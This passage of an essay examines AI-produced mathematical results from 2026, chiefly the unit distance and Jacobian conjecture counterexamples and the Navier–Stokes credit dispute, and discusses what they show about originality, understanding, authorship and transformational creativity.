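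The basic test of usefulness for a conjecture is whether the answer is correct, and both results pass. Erdős had offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof of his conjecture. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues have since used techniques similar to those in the unit distance proof to solve another of Erdős's open problems, the sum-product conjecture. Even so, Bloom thinks some geometers will be disappointed, because a proof that Erdős was right would probably have required powerful new geometric tools.

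### What specialists had expected

Noga Alon writes that Erdős was commonly believed to be right. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little but never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. For a specialist who gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, its disproof would have had a surprisal of 4.3 bits.

How mathematicians heard the news affected how surprised they were. Gowers at first thought that a model had proved the conjecture, and spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. Bloom was also less surprised once he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less surprised again when he learned that it generalised Erdős's own grid.

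Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it:

Difficulty = 2^k + t

where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert then needs. The power of 2 is there because an expert without the hints could try every possible sequence of k bits. "Look for a counterexample" might take only one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers would count it as more than one, because so few experts expected a counterexample to exist. He guesses that the total for this proof is fairly small, and smaller than for Guth and Katz's solution of a related problem of Erdős's, which involved several surprising ideas.

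If so little help was needed, it seems odd that nobody found the construction earlier. Bloom's explanation is that a mathematician had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove it, believe the grid was worth generalising, and know the relevant number theory. If each of these independently applied to one mathematician in ten, all four would apply to one in 10,000. AlphaGo's policy network assigned the same probability to move 37.

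Sawin adds that the obvious way to generalise the grid is discouraging, because any single number field gives the same bound that Erdős got, and there was no sign that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from fields of limited size. He had also considered letting their size grow, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group of experts like the nine would have found the counterexample if asked to look for one, though nobody had a reason to ask.

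The evidence about the Jacobian conjecture is more about how hard the counterexample was to find than about what mathematicians believed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, Terence Tao says that the map at first looks like "a massive miracle". Its polynomials have degree up to seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree 18, and every coefficient of that determinant except the constant has to be zero. Tao counts 1,299 such conditions, although the formula in the post gives 1,329. Three general polynomials of this degree have only 360 adjustable coefficients, 120 each. Because the conditions far outnumber the coefficients, Tao thinks a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find a solution.

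This is good evidence against blind luck, but a search that exploits some hidden structure could have much better odds. Tao describes such a structure, which mathematicians worked out after the announcement. Consider multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can come from three different pairs, depending on which factor we take as the linear one:

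- (x − 1) and (x² − 5x + 6)
- (x − 2) and (x² − 4x + 3)
- (x − 3) and (x² − 3x + 2)

So three inputs give the same output. But if we change one pair slightly, we can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor, so nearby pairs have different products. With suitable restrictions on the polynomials, this multiplication becomes the counterexample.

A reader who knows this will no longer find the three matching points surprising, but may still be surprised that the restricted set of pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for that equivalence.

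### Who chose what

The table applies three of the earlier questions about agency to the two results.

| | Unit distance | Jacobian conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem** | OpenAI, as one of a set of Erdős problems | Akhil Mathew, who prompted the question |
| **Approach** | Mostly the model | Claude Fable, with an unknown amount of guidance |
| **Selection and checking** | OpenAI's researchers, then outside mathematicians | Alpöge, then others with proof checkers |

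According to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the OpenAI model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof. Alon and colleagues write that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

The model's most important choice of means was to look for a counterexample. Arul Shankar, who studied the model's reasoning, says that most of it was devoted to disproving the conjecture, though the prevailing opinion was that the conjecture was true. Shankar suggests that this reflects some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and "a predisposition to attempt constructions". A predisposition would be closer to a habit than a decision. Researchers could investigate this by giving the model obscure conjectures that have already been settled,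 half of them true. If the model chooses its approach by weighing the evidence, it should look for counterexamples more often when the conjecture is false.

A smaller choice looks more deliberate. The model could have built its sequence of fields in steps of degree 2 or degree 3, and it used 3. The mathematicians found degree 2 slightly simpler to write down and weren't sure why the model avoided it, but one line of its reasoning mentions "nuisances" that disappear with 3. We therefore have evidence that the model rejected one of two options based on a criterion, which is more than we have for Haiku's rhyme. Researchers could test the stated reason by telling the model how to deal with the nuisances and checking whether it still used 3.

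People also selected which result to publish. Daniel Litt observes that the best autonomous mathematics by AI has come from working through whole lists of problems, whereas a mathematician chooses a few questions out of curiosity. Wood points out that the published proof doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. We would need to see those failures to judge how well the model can tell a good idea from a bad one without help.

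### What the reasoning shows

OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's reasoning trace for the unit distance proof, but Smithsonian Magazine describes it as a "rewritten summary" and notes that the original output is not public.

Shankar reports that the model went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics. Once it reached the crucial idea, in a paragraph that starts "Suppose optimistically that", it worked towards the proof quite methodically. Another passage raises the possibility that the best arrangements require number fields of enormous degree, and that this may be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". We might call this an insight if a person had written it, because it turns an apparent obstacle into the way forward.

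However, a rewritten summary is poor evidence that an idea came suddenly, because someone who shortens a trace can easily remove the steps that led up to the idea. With the original trace and access to the model, researchers could restart the model from successive points in the trace and measure when a correct proof became likely. Even the full trace might leave out a lot. Gowers suspects that "actual thought" may lie behind each written step.

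It is also unclear how independent the idea was of the model's existing knowledge and methods. Gowers thinks it is natural to move from the grid to other number fields, and the theory of those fields was already in the literature. Trying many known ideas in quick succession may resemble Goodyear working through every substance in the laboratory more than Kekulé's dream. But Sawin's argument shows that the obvious generalisation would not have worked, so the model had to do more than apply a routine.

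*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes another system, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, that reached the same central construction without internet access. It needed 15 rounds of exploration and carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. This suggests a gradual search can find the idea. But the researchers ran the system after OpenAI's announcement, and any hint in their instructions that the conjecture was false would have made the search much easier.

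For the Jacobian map, we have the result but little information about how the AI found it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen note that the AI gave no explanation, and they try to explain the terms in the map. Tao's account shows one way to derive the map but doesn't show whether Claude Fable used it. The model might have started from multiplying polynomials, from some other structure or from a long series of calculations. Each of these would affect an assessment of spontaneity differently, even though the resulting map would be the same.

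### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Originality, as Kronfeldner uses the word, depends on whether the maker copied an earlier original. Originality in this sense was publicly disputed in September 2026, over work on the equations that describe how fluids flow. The open question, as Quanta Magazine explains it, is whether an infinitesimally small part of a fluid can begin to flow infinitely fast. The Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize, allows a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that the speed can become infinite in this version. Twelve hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced related results with Alpöge.

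According to Willison, a programmer and blogger, Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on the problem and relied heavily on Claude and Codex. Buckmaster says that on 15 August they proved a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, using a smooth outside force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach, and Buckmaster wrote in a public statement quoted by Live Science that he knew of almost nobody else working on it. On 3 September, Buckmaster heard through Alpöge that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted the same method. He alleges that OpenAI sent the prompt that led to its proof only after learning of their progress. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions or given it access to them.

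Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denies any connection between its proof and Alpöge and Buckmaster's research. OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and realised only later that the rumours were about Alpöge and Buckmaster. Its agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first of them started. OpenAI also says that it did not see the pair's unpublished work and that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

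The accounts agree that a rumour about the pair's work prompted OpenAI to try. Such a rumour can be an advantage. Bloom explained that the sum-product problem was solved after the unit distance proof because people who know something might be possible are "willing to try a bit harder". But nobody can copy a solution from a rumour that it exists, so the rumour would not make OpenAI's proof unoriginal in Kronfeldner's sense.

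The disagreement is about whether anything more specific got through. Hearing that Buckmaster and Alpöge had used a smooth force would have been a valuable hint, since so few people were using one, and their Codex sessions could have supplied parts of the argument. The similarity could also have an innocent explanation, since both sides had access to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work.

To settle this, we would need the dated prompts, the agents' messages and a record of the model's training data. Comparing the two proofs and scoring their novelty would not be enough. OpenAI could also give the problem, without mentioning a force, to a version of the model trained before the Codex sessions. If that version found the same method, we would know that the model could have found it alone, but not whether it did.

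Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their own solution in November. Their solution requires no outside force, so it goes further than OpenAI's proof, but it doesn't show what influenced what in September.

Wood raises a milder form of the same problem about the unit distance proof, which did not properly cite several closely related papers. If a person left them out, mathematicians would assume the person hadn't read them and had thought of the ideas independently. We can't assume this about a model trained on much of the literature. Based on the model's reasoning, Victor Wang thinks it probably did use the papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

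### Who counts as the author

Mathematicians and AI companies also disagree about how to sign such work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves authorship for people. Quanta Magazine's "What does authorship mean in the age of AI?" (November 2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The unit distance paper followed OpenAI's practice and named no individuals.

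These practices give credit for different things. Listing Claude in the byline identifies what produced the argument, but a model can't answer for mistakes as a human author can. Signing as a company makes someone responsible without showing who did what. Reserving authorship for people ensures that someone answers for the paper, but readers might credit them with ideas that came from a model. A short statement of who chose the problem, suggested the approach and checked the proof would be more informative than any of these bylines.

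Some papers already include statements about AI. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, looked for these statements in a week of new submissions in two fields and wrote to authors about reporting their methods properly.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem reliably showed that somebody had found a new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists argue that AI companies announce results too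 quickly to explain their methods or cite earlier work, and that a flood of true-or-false answers could harm the field.

A test that scores only whether a proof is new and correct would miss this. If understanding counts as part of usefulness, which is reasonable, a proof checker can't give the whole score. The Jacobian map was correct when it was announced, and it became much easier to understand once people worked out the geometry behind it. Pagel describes a more extreme case from November, in which Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. A computer can confirm the formal proof, but it is 17 million lines long, so no person will read it all.

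Not everyone shares the medallists' concerns. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that mathematics is about understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries.

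Bloom asks whether an AI proof has taught us something new about the problem. For the unit distance proof, his answer is "a moderated yes", because the proof shows that deep number theory has more to contribute to geometry than anyone suspected. Mathematicians could score what a proof teaches separately from its correctness, perhaps by counting how many other problems its method has helped to solve a year later.

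### Whether the results are transformational

Boden requires creative ideas to be new, surprising and valuable, and both counterexamples qualify. It is harder to say whether either is transformational, meaning that it changes the rules of a conceptual space. A month before the unit distance result, Franceschelli and Musolesi argued in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that agents cannot approach this type of creativity. They distinguish interpolation (searching between known examples) and extrapolation (searching beyond them) from "hyperpolation", which alters or drops one of the dimensions that define the field. They would accept something like a new kind of non-Euclidean geometry or an unprecedented artistic style as evidence of hyperpolation.

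The Jacobian map falls short of this. It is an ordinary polynomial map that mathematicians could have written down at any time. It changed their beliefs about what the space contains but did not change the rules of the space, so it fits Boden's description of exploratory creativity.

The unit distance proof comes closer. Erdős fixed the number field and varied the primes, and the model did the reverse, which Shankar says "changes this paradigm quite a bit". Whether this counts as a change in the rules depends, as with Bundy's rugby board, on which space we have in mind. It may well look like one to a geometer who had only ever worked with grids. But Shankar adds that this kind of exchange is familiar in some parts of number theory, so to a number theorist the proof may look more like a clever combination of known methods.

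So neither result refutes the April claim, but they weaken the argument behind it. That argument was that an agent can only fill gaps in what people already know, because it runs on a statistical model of human language. Filling a gap was enough to overturn a belief that specialists had held for decades, and the argument doesn't establish how large a gap has to be before filling it changes the field.

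Both models also answered questions that people had posed, which gave them little opportunity to change the rules. Gowers expects AI to become good at formulating definitions, building theories and asking interesting questions soon. If a model came up with a definition while working on something else, and mathematicians then adopted it for their own problems, that would be much stronger evidence of transformational creativity than another solved conjecture.
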